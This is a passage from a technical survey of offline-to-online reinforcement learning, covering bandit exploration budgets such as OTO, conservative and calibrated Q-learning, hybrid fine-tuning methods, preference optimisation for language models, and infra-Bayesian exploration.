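The first bound, on regret against the logging policy, is LCB's bound, $n\beta$, plus the allowance $n\alpha\beta$, which gives $(1+\alpha)n\beta$. If the horizon is unknown, the factor $1+\alpha$ becomes $1+2\alpha$, because the provisional horizon can be up to twice the true one.

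The second bound is on regret against the best arm. Its sum resembles UCB's, but each sample in the dataset saves one pull. The plus sign means that an arm with enough samples contributes zero. The next term accounts for regret from the rounds in which the agent plays LCB for lack of budget. This term grows with $n$ only through $\delta$, so if the agent is used for long enough, its regret grows at UCB's rate. The final $k$ allows for one extra pull of each arm.

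Sentenac and colleagues state the theorem for every round up to $n$, but when the horizon is known, their proof of the first bound covers only the last round. Before then, the agent may be well behind the logging policy because it has spent its credit on exploration. The version with the provisional horizon is better suited to a deployment that might stop early, because its proof covers every round. The intervals are the right width for rewards between 0 and 1, but would have to be twice as wide for some of the other distributions the paper allows.

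The choice of $\alpha$ trades one bound against the other. If the data are balanced, the LCB term is of order $\sqrt{km}/\alpha$, which is no larger than UCB's worst case once $n$ reaches $m$. If the data are concentrated on a few arms, the LCB term is about $\sqrt{k}$ times larger, and canceling the difference requires $\alpha=\sqrt{k}$.

The constants in the theorem's bound are large. For the two-arm dataset with 10,000 rounds, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=1/n^2$, the LCB term alone is about 6,600. If the arms differed by 0.3, an agent that always pulled the worse one would have a regret of only 3,000. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how regret grows than of how large it would be in any realistic deployment.

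### Experiments with simulated and advertising data

The simulations test OTO on two problems. The first is the 20-arm bandit on which LCB lost 0.25 per round by never trying the best arm. In the second, every tested arm gives a reward with probability 0.5 and every untested arm with probability 0.25, so the logging policy is already optimal. The horizons are 200 and 2,000 rounds, with $\alpha=0.2$ and 200 runs of each combination.

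When the logging policy was optimal, OTO explored at first, ran out of budget and played LCB until the end. When there was a better untested arm, it did the same over 200 rounds because it hadn't found that arm in time. Over 2,000 rounds, it never switched to LCB and did about as well as UCB. This is better than the theorem guarantees. For 2,000 rounds, the first bound allows a loss of about 1,020 against the logging policy, but pulling a 0.25 arm every time would lose only 500.

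With an unknown horizon and $\alpha=0.6$, the agent explored in bursts. It eventually behaved like UCB when UCB was the better rule, but it lost some reward by returning to LCB at the shorter provisional horizons.

Sentenac and colleagues also tested OTO on mobile advertising records from the company Avazu. They trained a model to predict clicks, let it choose from ten adverts 30,000 times, and trained six new models on the resulting log. The bandit's arms were the prediction models, and a click earned a reward of 1.

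The log was misleading about which model to use. On held-out log data, the original model had a prediction error of 0.666, compared with 0.566 for the best new model. On an unbiased sample of adverts, the original model's error was 0.394 and the new model's was 0.640. The model chosen from the log consistently earned less than the bandit algorithms.

When a model trained on the original unbiased data was added as a better alternative, LCB beat UCB over 3,000 rounds and UCB beat LCB over 300,000. OTO came close to the winner both times. When the original model was the best available, LCB won at both horizons. OTO nearly matched it with $\alpha$ at 0.3 or 1, but behaved more like UCB with $\alpha=5$.

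### Counting episodes instead of lost reward

For Markov decision processes, most of the theory is about how many episodes an agent needs to find a good policy, regardless of the rewards it collects along the way. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a reference policy that it can run or ignore. The agent must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in as few episodes as possible.

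One option is to run the reference policy, collect the data and apply a pessimistic offline algorithm. Another is to ignore it and explore optimistically. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the numbers of episodes are, for small $\varepsilon$ and without constants and logarithms,

$$\text{pessimistic:}\ \frac{H^3SC^*}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{optimistic:}\ \frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

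where $C^*$ measures how poorly the reference policy covers the optimal one. With 20 actions and $C^*=5$, pessimism needs a quarter as many episodes. With $C^*=50$, the agent should ignore the reference policy.

Xie and colleagues prove that when $C^*$ is at least 2, no algorithm, including one that mixes the two approaches, can do better in the worst case than the smaller of the two figures, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. In the hard problems used in the proof, the reference policy chooses evenly among a few actions, one of which is the best. The agent learns from it which actions to consider but not which is best, so it still has to test each one.

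A mixture does help if the reference policy is good only for the first $h$ steps. The agent follows it for those steps and explores optimistically from there to the end. Then it goes back and learns the early steps pessimistically from the reference policy's data, using cautious estimates of what the later steps are worth. If $C$ is the coverage ratio for the early steps, this takes about

$$\frac{H^2hSC+(H-h)^3SAC^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

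episodes. With 20 steps, 20 actions, $h=18$ and $C=2$, that is roughly a tenth of what optimistic exploration from scratch would need.

In hybrid reinforcement learning, the agent has a dataset and can also interact with the environment. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts only the new interactions, and by that measure combining the two sources provably beats using either alone. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for policy finetuning, because there the agent has to use episodes to collect the reference policy's data.

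Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, use optimism and pessimism at different stages. Their agent adds the dataset to its own experience and acts optimistically throughout. At the end, it chooses the policy with the highest lower bound. With $N_0$ recorded episodes and $N_1$ new ones, the final policy's loss and the regret along the way are of the order of

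$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C_{\text{opt}}+N_1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{N_1}{\sqrt{N_0/C_{\text{sub}}+N_1}}.$$

$C_{\text{opt}}$ is small if the data cover the optimal policy, and $C_{\text{sub}}$ is small if they cover the inferior ones. For example, 30,000 recorded episodes with $C_{\text{opt}}=10$ are as useful as 3,000 new ones, so an agent that collects 1,000 new episodes ends with half the loss it would have without the recorded data.

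An expert's records are therefore good for choosing a final policy but may do little to reduce regret, because an optimistic agent still has to check the actions the expert avoided. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, starting with data from an optimal policy gave slightly higher regret than starting with none, since the agent went straight to the actions missing from the data. OTO's budget is meant to limit this kind of exploration. Huang and colleagues measure regret only against the optimal policy, so their agent has no comparable limit on how far its performance may fall below the logging policy's.

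### Beyond separate arms

*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the budget to arms whose mean rewards are a linear function of known features, so a sample of one arm gives information about similar arms. The regret bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of arms. As with OTO, regret against the best arm grows more slowly than $n$, and regret against the logging policy is of the same order as LCB's.

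Their algorithm, LinOtO, does not count future rounds toward its exploration budget, so it must play LCB until it has saved enough to explore. With the same benchmark, the two-arm agent would first try arm 2 by round 18 under this rule, however long the deployment. Under OTO, it would try arm 2 in round 1 of any deployment of at least 18 rounds. Saving first delays the discovery of a better arm, but it keeps total reward above the benchmark at every round, provided the confidence intervals hold.

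In simulations with 100 arms, 20 features and 100 samples spread over ten inferior arms, LinOtO's regret stayed close to LCB's over 1,000 rounds and was similar to UCB's over 8,000. These averages come from only five runs. The theory assumes that whoever collected the data fixed the sample counts in advance, which excludes logging policies that reacted to results. Chandak and colleagues leave that case open, along with non-linear rewards and environments that change after the data are collected.

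*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) allows the recorded data to come from a different environment than the one the agent acts in, but it again measures regret against the optimal policy. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets a budget, but on the number of new interactions rather than the reward lost in them.

None of these results gives an agent in a Markov decision process both of OTO's guarantees. Sentenac and colleagues expect their approach to extend to this setting but have not proved that it does. Traps are one obstacle. If an exploratory action can put the logging policy's rewards permanently out of reach, the agent cannot rely on credit for future safe rounds.

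## Conservative value estimates in deep reinforcement learning

LCB and OTO both set their penalties by counting samples. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so its counts are nearly all zero or one. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to generalize from one state to similar ones, but confidence intervals for large networks are extremely hard to compute, so practical methods make their estimates pessimistic in other ways.

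The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy. Training moves each estimate towards a target, $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the current policy would take there. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed and may contain no example of $a'$ in $s'$. If the network overestimates the value of $a'$, the error enters the target and spreads to earlier states, and the policy shifts towards that action. The agent collects no new data that could correct the error.

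### Lowering the values of missing actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, adds a term to the usual squared error:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{log}}}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers whichever action values are currently highest. The term after it raises the values of actions in the data, which the logging policy $\pi_{\text{log}}$ chose. The two effects roughly cancel for actions that appear often in the data, but the values of missing actions are only lowered.

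A simpler version replaces the logarithm with the average value under the learned policy $\pi$. If the values fit in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \bar y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target. Take the dataset with 100 samples of arm 1, averaging 0.6, and two of arm 2, averaging 0.9. With $\alpha=0.05$ and a policy that picks the arms equally often, arm 1's value rises slightly to 0.62 and arm 2's falls to −0.33. The policy's estimated value drops from 0.75 to 0.15. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a large enough $\alpha$, this last figure is a lower bound on what the policy really earns. The values of single actions may still be too high.

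Unlike LCB's penalty, this one depends on proportions. It would be just as large with 10,000 and 200 samples, so the designer has to reduce $\alpha$ as data accumulate. The penalty also grows when good behaviour is a small part of a mixed dataset. A policy loses $\alpha$ if it always takes an action found in half the data, and $9\alpha$ if that action is found in a tenth of it. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random data rose.

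Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. According to the review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the penalty tends to make the estimates far too low without the term that raises them for recorded actions.

Other methods apply the penalty within a learned model of the environment. MOPO, also from 2020, trains several networks to predict the next state and reward, and lets the agent practise on their predictions. It subtracts $\lambda U(s,a)$ from each predicted reward, where $U$ measures the model's uncertainty. MOReL, from the same year, instead ends the imagined episode with a low reward if the networks disagree too much about an action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on twelve standard datasets of simulated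 running robots, where 100 is roughly an expert's score. It lists average scores of 61.6 for CQL, 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for VIPO, the best conservative method in the comparison.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

Pessimism is also common in agents that learn online. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, two widely used algorithms, each train a policy network (the actor) together with two value networks (the critics), and use the lower of the two critics' estimates. This counteracts the optimizer's curse. It is also a lower confidence bound of a crude kind, because

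$$\min(Q_1,Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}.$$

The first part is the average estimate, and the second measures the critics' disagreement.

In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) describe how relying on the lower estimate can make an agent explore too little, which they call pessimistic underexploration. The actor samples actions from a bell curve, which it moves towards the peak of the lower estimate and which narrows as it gets close. If the peak is an error, the agent needs to sample distant actions to discover it, but it has almost stopped doing so. The paper gives evidence of this in a simulated four-legged robot. SAC rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied, which stops the curve from collapsing completely but doesn't direct the agent to actions whose values are most uncertain.

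Their remedy, Optimistic Actor-Critic, uses both ends of the range. It trains the critics and the final policy on the lower estimate, but chooses actions during training with an upper one,

$$Q_{\text{UB}} = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} + \beta\,\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}.$$

Suppose the critics estimate the value of a familiar action at 6.4 and 6.5, and that of an unfamiliar one at 5 and 8. The lower estimates are 6.4 and 5, so the actor favours the familiar action. With $\beta=1$, the upper estimates are 6.5 and 8, which favours the unfamiliar one. The algorithm shifts the bell curve a limited distance in the direction in which the upper estimate rises fastest. The limit keeps the agent near actions for which the estimates are meaningful, and makes catastrophic actions less likely. Ciosek and colleagues report state-of-the-art sample efficiency on a simulated humanoid. However, two critics that learn from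 the same targets can give similar estimates that are both wrong, so the difference between their estimates is a rough guide to the agent's uncertainty.

The right amount of optimism may change during training. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) subtracts an optimistic shift from the weight on the uncertainty penalty and gradually reduces the shift to zero. The agent seeks out uncertain actions early on and returns to its usual objective by the end.

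*DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) trains a range of critics, from optimistic to pessimistic, and improves the policy using the median of their errors. If $\delta$ is the difference between a target and the current estimate, an optimistic critic replaces it with $(e^{\beta\delta}-1)/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, a $\delta$ of 1 becomes 1.72, while a $\delta$ of −1 becomes only −0.63, so targets above the estimate get more weight. Pessimistic critics give more weight to targets below it. The method learned successfully on all its benchmark tasks. Unlike UCB's optimism, which responds to missing data, this optimism responds to lucky outcomes, so when rewards are random, an optimistic critic's estimates stay too high however much data it sees.

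### The drop when fine-tuning begins

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found that performance can collapse when an agent trained on recorded data with a conservative method starts learning online. During offline training, it does no harm if every value is far too low, since only the order of the actions matters. But once the agent is online, it gets accurate evidence about some actions while the others keep their low values, so a worse action can end up ranked above a better one.

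For example, suppose the agent's usual action is worth 10, but CQL estimates its value at 2. The agent tries a mediocre alternative worth 5, and the alternative's estimated value rises towards 5. The alternative now has the higher estimate, so the policy shifts to it. The agent recovers only after it has gathered enough data to raise the other estimates too. In this case, pessimism makes the agent explore actions that it had good reason to avoid.

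Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, limits how far CQL can push values down. It replaces the average value under the learned policy in CQL's penalty with

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\text{log}}(s)\big)\big].$$

$V^{\text{log}}(s)$ is the value of the logging policy, which the designer can estimate from the total rewards in the records. Once $Q(s,a)$ falls below this value, lowering $Q$ further does not reduce the loss. If the logging policy is worth 6 in the example, the usual action's estimated value stays at about 6 or above, so an alternative worth 5 no longer looks better. An alternative worth 7 could still look better, so a worse logging policy gives weaker protection.

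Nakamoto and colleagues split the regret in episode $k$ into two parts:

$$V^*-V^{\pi_k} = \big(V^*-\max_a Q_k\big) + \big(\max_a Q_k - V^{\pi_k}\big).$$

An optimistic estimate keeps the first part from being positive, and a pessimistic one does the same for the second. Ordinary CQL controls only the second part, while Cal-QL is designed to keep both small.

They tested it on eleven tasks, in which simulated robots cross mazes, work in a kitchen and handle objects. Scores range from 0 to 100. Regret is averaged over fine-tuning, and its worst possible value is 1.

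| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL, which keeps the policy close to the data | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC with no conservative penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC with the recorded data, no offline stage | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Calibration matters most when the data are narrow. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations and some imitations of them, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. In a medium-sized maze with varied data, both ended at 98.

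### Dropping conservatism online

Later work found that an agent can drop the penalty after it goes online if it handles the change well, although a reader might conclude from the third row of the table that it should stay conservative.

RLPD, introduced by Ball and co-authors in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), trains an ordinary online agent from scratch, with no offline stage. Half of each training batch comes from the recorded data and half from the agent's own experience. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots that builds on RLPD, lists two other changes to the standard algorithm: the agent makes many updates per step, and its networks use layer normalisation, which rescales their internal signals and makes frequent updates more stable. Drawing half of every batch from each source worked better than loading the recorded data into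 the agent's memory at the start. When there was a lot of mediocre data, loading it at the start helped early on but later held the agent back.

Comparisons of RLPD and Cal-QL have produced conflicting results. Nakamoto and colleagues found that with 20 updates per step, Cal-QL generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final performance, with less regret. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found that RLPD outperformed Cal-QL in three environments despite having no pre-training.

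Zhou and colleagues also tested agents that discard the recorded data when they go online. On a kitchen task, the performance of CQL and IQL dropped to nearly zero and didn't recover, while Cal-QL recovered but got no better than before. Zhou and colleagues trace the failure to what they call a downward spiral in the targets. The agent's first online steps take it to states where its next action is missing from the old data, so CQL has pushed that action's value down. The low value enters the target for the step the agent has just taken, then the targets for earlier steps. If the agent still uses a conservative penalty, the penalty pushes the values down further.

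Warm-start RL first runs the pre-trained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and stores the resulting data. It then discards the pre-training data and trains with SAC, using ten critics and four updates per step. The initial steps record the rewards the existing policy gets before training changes it. Performance still dipped at first, but it recovered quickly, and the method beat the alternatives on seven simulated tasks. Replacing SAC with Cal-QL in the online stage made learning much slower.

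In a peg-insertion task on a real robot arm, the offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes, including 11 of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, which used the same recorded data without pre-training, had no successes after 50 minutes. The experiment covers only one task and few trials. The starting policy was also trained with Cal-QL, so the result supports dropping conservatism during online training but doesn't show that offline training can do without it.

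### Offline learning without a penalty

Benchmark scores may reveal less than they appear to about pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. Li and Cheng (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline algorithms on the wrong rewards, replacing every reward with zero or with its negative. On many benchmark datasets, the algorithms still learned safe policies that performed well by the true rewards. A pessimistic agent tends to stay close to its data, whatever the rewards. If the data mostly record sensible behaviour, the agent has to behave sensibly to stay close to them for long. Pessimism still helps in these cases, though not in the way its designers intended, and a high score may owe more to how the data were collected than to accurate values.

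Ni and colleagues challenge the need for an explicit penalty more directly. Their agent, NEUBAY, averages over possible environments instead of preparing for the worst one, and it can adapt after deployment. They begin with a problem much like the one with arms A and B. One arm gives a reward half the time, the data contain nothing about the other, and the agent has 100 rounds. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always pulls the known arm, but without the penalty it briefly tries the other arm and keeps whichever is better.

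In the ten-round problem, suppose half of the agent's models value B at 0.8 per round and half at 0.2. Their standard deviation is 0.3, so each pull of B carries a penalty of $0.3\lambda$. If B is good, the agent keeps pulling it after the first try, for a total of $8-3\lambda$. If B is bad, the agent switches to A after one pull, for a total of $4.7-0.3\lambda$. The average is $6.35-1.65\lambda$, compared with 5.0 for always pulling A, so the agent never tries B if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.82. Part of the trouble is that the penalty is fixed by the dataset, so it applies to all ten pulls of a good B even though the first pull reveals whether B is good.

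This is consistent with the results that favour LCB, which concern an agent that must commit to one choice. NEUBAY's dataset is fixed, but its policy chooses actions based on what has happened since deployment.

Without a penalty, something else has to keep values from growing too high. Ni and colleagues use long imagined episodes. If the agent follows a model for $H$ steps, its target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j} + \gamma^H Q(s_{t+H},a_{t+H}).$$

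The first part comes from the model's predicted rewards, and the second from the network's own estimate, which is more likely to be too high. With $\gamma=0.99$, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.13 after 200. Errors in the model also build up over long episodes, so NEUBAY stops an episode when the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the data. On most tasks, its longest episodes run for hundreds of steps.

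In results published in 2026, NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On average, it still scored below the best conservative methods that use a learned model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Running robots (D4RL, 12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running robots (NeoRL, 9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
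| Robot hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

It did best with poor or moderately varied data, where it was among the top methods on 10 of 18 datasets, compared with 3 of 15 for narrow data of medium quality. Adding a small penalty barely changed the average score on the D4RL robots, and a large one reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Following common practice, Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment, which an agent limited to its dataset could not do.

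NEUBAY is also cautious, since it limits its reliance on the models far from the data by stopping imagined episodes when the models' disagreement gets too high. However, when this limit was set much lower, value estimates grew out of control and NEUBAY's average score on the D4RL robots fell to 22.5. The experiments show that an agent can sometimes restrict where it uses its predictions instead of lowering the rewards it predicts.

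### One term for optimism and pessimism in language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. A person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward function $r$ to these choices. They usually assume that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$, where $x$ is the prompt. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards while staying close to the model they started with. The problem is offline if the preference data is fixed, and online if the developers keep collecting comparisons of the model's new answers.

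Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, handle both with one objective, which needs no estimate of uncertainty:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r\big\{\ell(r,\mathcal{D}) - \text{sign}\cdot\alpha\cdot J^*(r)\big\}, \qquad J^*(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how poorly $r$ explains the recorded choices. $J(r,\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the starting model. The sign is $+1$ online and $-1$ offline. Among reward functions that explain the choices about equally well, the online version therefore favors one under which the best policy earns a high reward, and the offline version favors one under which the best policy earns little.

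There is one complication. Adding 10 to every reward would raise $J^*$ by 10 without changing any predicted choice. Mei and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration" policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The objective then simplifies to a loss on the language model itself:

$$\min_\pi\ \ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \text{sign}\cdot\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

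Here $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that does without a separate reward function. In online training, the extra term makes the calibration policy's answers less likely, which pushes the model towards new answers. In offline training, the term makes the calibration policy's answers more likely, so if that policy is the starting model, the term keeps the trained model closer to it.

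For rewards that are linear in known features, Mei and colleagues prove that regret over $T$ online rounds grows as $\sqrt T$, and that the offline loss from $N$ comparisons shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ if the data have sufficient coverage. These are the usual rates, but the online bound also includes a factor of $e^{2C+C/\beta}$, where $C$ is a bound on the size of the reward parameters. With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 160,000.

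In the offline experiments, three language models learned to answer school science questions. DPO's accuracy fell after about 1,000 training iterations, a sign that the model was exploiting errors in what it had learned from the data, while the pessimistic version's accuracy held steady. The online evidence is weaker. In a summarisation task, the optimistic version improved less steadily than online DPO but ended ahead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the optimistic version's best win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 22.5 per cent, compared with 22.2 for repeated DPO. Without the adjustment, DPO was slightly ahead.

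Three other groups published similar methods at about the same time, and Mei and colleagues interpret them as different choices of the calibration policy. Zhang and co-authors tested an online version. Xie, Foster and co-authors proved regret bounds for another online version, which treats each word fragment the model produces as a separate action. Liu and co-authors analysed an offline version. In 2025, Yang and co-authors used the same kind of term to drive exploration in games with several learning agents. How to set $\alpha$ without prior information is still an open question, so the designer has to decide how optimistic or pessimistic the model should be.

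## A prior over credal sets as a source of exploration

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst within each of its hypotheses but takes a weighted average across them, and the averaging is often sufficient to make it explore. It needs neither an exploration bonus nor an uncertainty penalty. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism since 2020 to solve the broader problem of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly.

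### Hypotheses about part of the world

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy argues that this is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it models. The agent can only compute with hypotheses simpler than itself, so none can fully describe a world that contains the agent. A perfect prediction of its own behaviour would also lead to a paradox, because the agent could read the prediction and do the opposite.

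Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern the agent could compute. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the bits, so it will be wrong about many of them. A credal-set hypothesis can include every distribution under which every second bit is 0, which leaves the other bits open. The agent can then learn the regularity and use it without modeling anything else.

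Economists already used sets of distributions to represent ambiguity. Kosoy and Appel's contribution was to use them as the hypotheses of a reinforcement learner, with a prior over the hypotheses. If hypothesis $M_i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and assigns policy $\pi$ the credal set $M_i(\pi)$ of distributions over histories, the value of the policy is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{p \in M_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_p[R],$$

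where $R$ is the total reward. Brittany Gelb's introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses losses instead of rewards, so its agent minimises the largest expected loss, which amounts to the same thing.

It is safer to read a hypothesis's weight as a measure of how much the agent cares about doing well if that hypothesis holds than as the probability that it is the true one, because several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, if every second bit is 0, then so is every fourth bit.

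### Mixing hypotheses or merging them

In the ten-round problem, the agent can have one hypothesis for each kind of B. There are two ways to combine them:

$$\text{mixture:}\ \Big\{\sum_i w_i p_i : p_i \in M_i(\pi)\Big\}, \qquad\qquad \text{union:}\ \text{conv}\Big(\bigcup_i M_i(\pi)\Big).$$

Here "conv" means adding every average of the distributions in the sets, which makes the union convex. Aryal and colleagues call the two operations classical and Knightian mixtures. In a mixture, nature picks one distribution from each hypothesis, and the prior weights determine how much each pick counts. Nature can make each pick separately, so the lower expectation of the mixture is the weighted sum in the formula for $V(\pi)$. A union has no weights, and nature also picks the hypothesis.

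| Policy | Guaranteed if B is good | Guaranteed if B is bad | Mixture, equal weights | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always B | 7.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Try B once | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

With the mixture, trying B once is worth 5.8, the average of 7.0 and 4.6, so the agent explores. With the union, trying B once is worth 4.6, so the agent always pulls A.

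The mixture is a single credal set, so the agent that explores still chooses by the worst case. But every distribution in its set gives B a probability of exactly one half of being good. The union also contains distributions under which B is certainly bad, and one of these is enough to stop exploration.

The figure of 5.8 averages two guarantees but is not itself guaranteed, since the agent may get only 4.6 if B is bad.

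### How much prior weight is enough

Let $w$ be the prior weight on the good kind and $N$ the number of rounds. If B is good, trying it guarantees $0.2N$ more than always pulling A. If B is bad, the agent may lose 0.4 on the first pull, and it then switches to A. The agent therefore explores if

$$w \times 0.2N > (1-w)\times 0.4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{w}{1-w} > \frac{2}{N}.$$

With ten rounds, the agent tries B if the odds on the good kind are better than 1 to 5, and with a thousand rounds, odds better than 1 to 500 are enough. So an agent that gives the good kind any positive weight, however small, will try B if the horizon is long enough. For an agent that discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ and plays indefinitely, the odds must exceed $2(1-\gamma)$, which also goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

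The ambiguity within each hypothesis still makes the agent somewhat more reluctant to explore. A Bayesian who assumes that B yields 0.8 if good and 0.2 if bad would try B at any odds above $1/N$. The infra-Bayesian agent needs odds above $2/N$, because it counts on only 0.7 from a good B and 0.1 from a bad one.

### From average regret to regret on each hypothesis

The same reasoning works for much larger sets of hypotheses. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the average reward per round that policy $\pi$ guarantees under hypothesis $M_i$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The policy's regret against the maximin value, the best possible guarantee, is then

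$$\text{Reg}_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi).$$

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, whose regret goes to zero under every hypothesis in the class as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With discounting, "average reward" means the discounted total multiplied by $1-\gamma$. A more patient agent has more time to learn, and in a learnable class it can use that time to do almost as well as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

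Suppose a finite class is learnable and $\pi_\gamma$ is a family of policies that learns it. Let $\pi^*_\gamma$ be the prior-optimal policy, the one with the highest value $V(\pi)$. Since the best possible guarantees don't depend on what the agent does, maximising value is the same as minimising prior-weighted regret. No regret is negative, so for every hypothesis

$$w_i\,\text{Reg}_i(\pi^*_\gamma) \;\le\; \sum_j w_j\,\text{Reg}_j(\pi^*_\gamma) \;\le\; \sum_j w_j\,\text{Reg}_j(\pi_\gamma) \;\to\; 0.$$

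Dividing by $w_i$ shows that the prior-optimal policy also learns every hypothesis with positive weight. It doesn't have to explore for its own sake, because failing to learn would leave it with more regret than a policy that learns. The result also holds for an infinite list of hypotheses, because finitely many of them carry all but an arbitrarily small part of the total weight.

In the two-arm problem with $N$ rounds, trying B once has no regret if B is good and at most $0.4/N$ per round if B is bad. If the prior gives the good kind a weight of 0.01, the inequality limits the prior-optimal policy's regret when B is good to $39.6/N$ per round. With 100 rounds this limit is about 0.4, so the agent can always pull A, which has a regret of 0.2 per round. With 1,000 rounds the limit is about 0.04, so the agent has to try B. The switch comes at 198 rounds, where the limit equals 0.2, and the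 threshold odds of $2/N$ give the same number.

The division by $w_i$ also shows that a low prior weight can make the agent take longer to learn a hypothesis but can't make it ignore the hypothesis forever. This applies both to unlikely hypotheses and to those the designer considers too complicated to deserve much weight.

### What can be learned

The argument is only useful if the class is learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof of learnability for bandits whose arms have credal sets of outcomes. The agent mostly pulls the arm with the highest average so far and keeps trying the others, but less and less often. Suppose one arm guarantees an average of 0.7. Nature may know the agent's policy and make another arm look better for a while. But once that arm's average falls below 0.7, the agent leaves it and so earns at least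 about 0.7 per round in the long run.

Kosoy has also proved learnability for environments with finitely many states, including states the agent can't observe directly. The result requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever nature does.

Without that condition, there may be traps. If one first move leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, and the agent can't tell which is which, no policy has low regret in both possible environments, so the class is unlearnable. The agent can still have a prior-optimal policy, but that policy just picks the move that is better in the environment with more prior weight.

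The ten-round problem changes similarly if it contains a trap, so that one pull of a bad B stops all rewards. The agent then tries B in the first round only if the weight on the good kind is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A longer horizon no longer helps, because the possible loss grows along with the possible gain.

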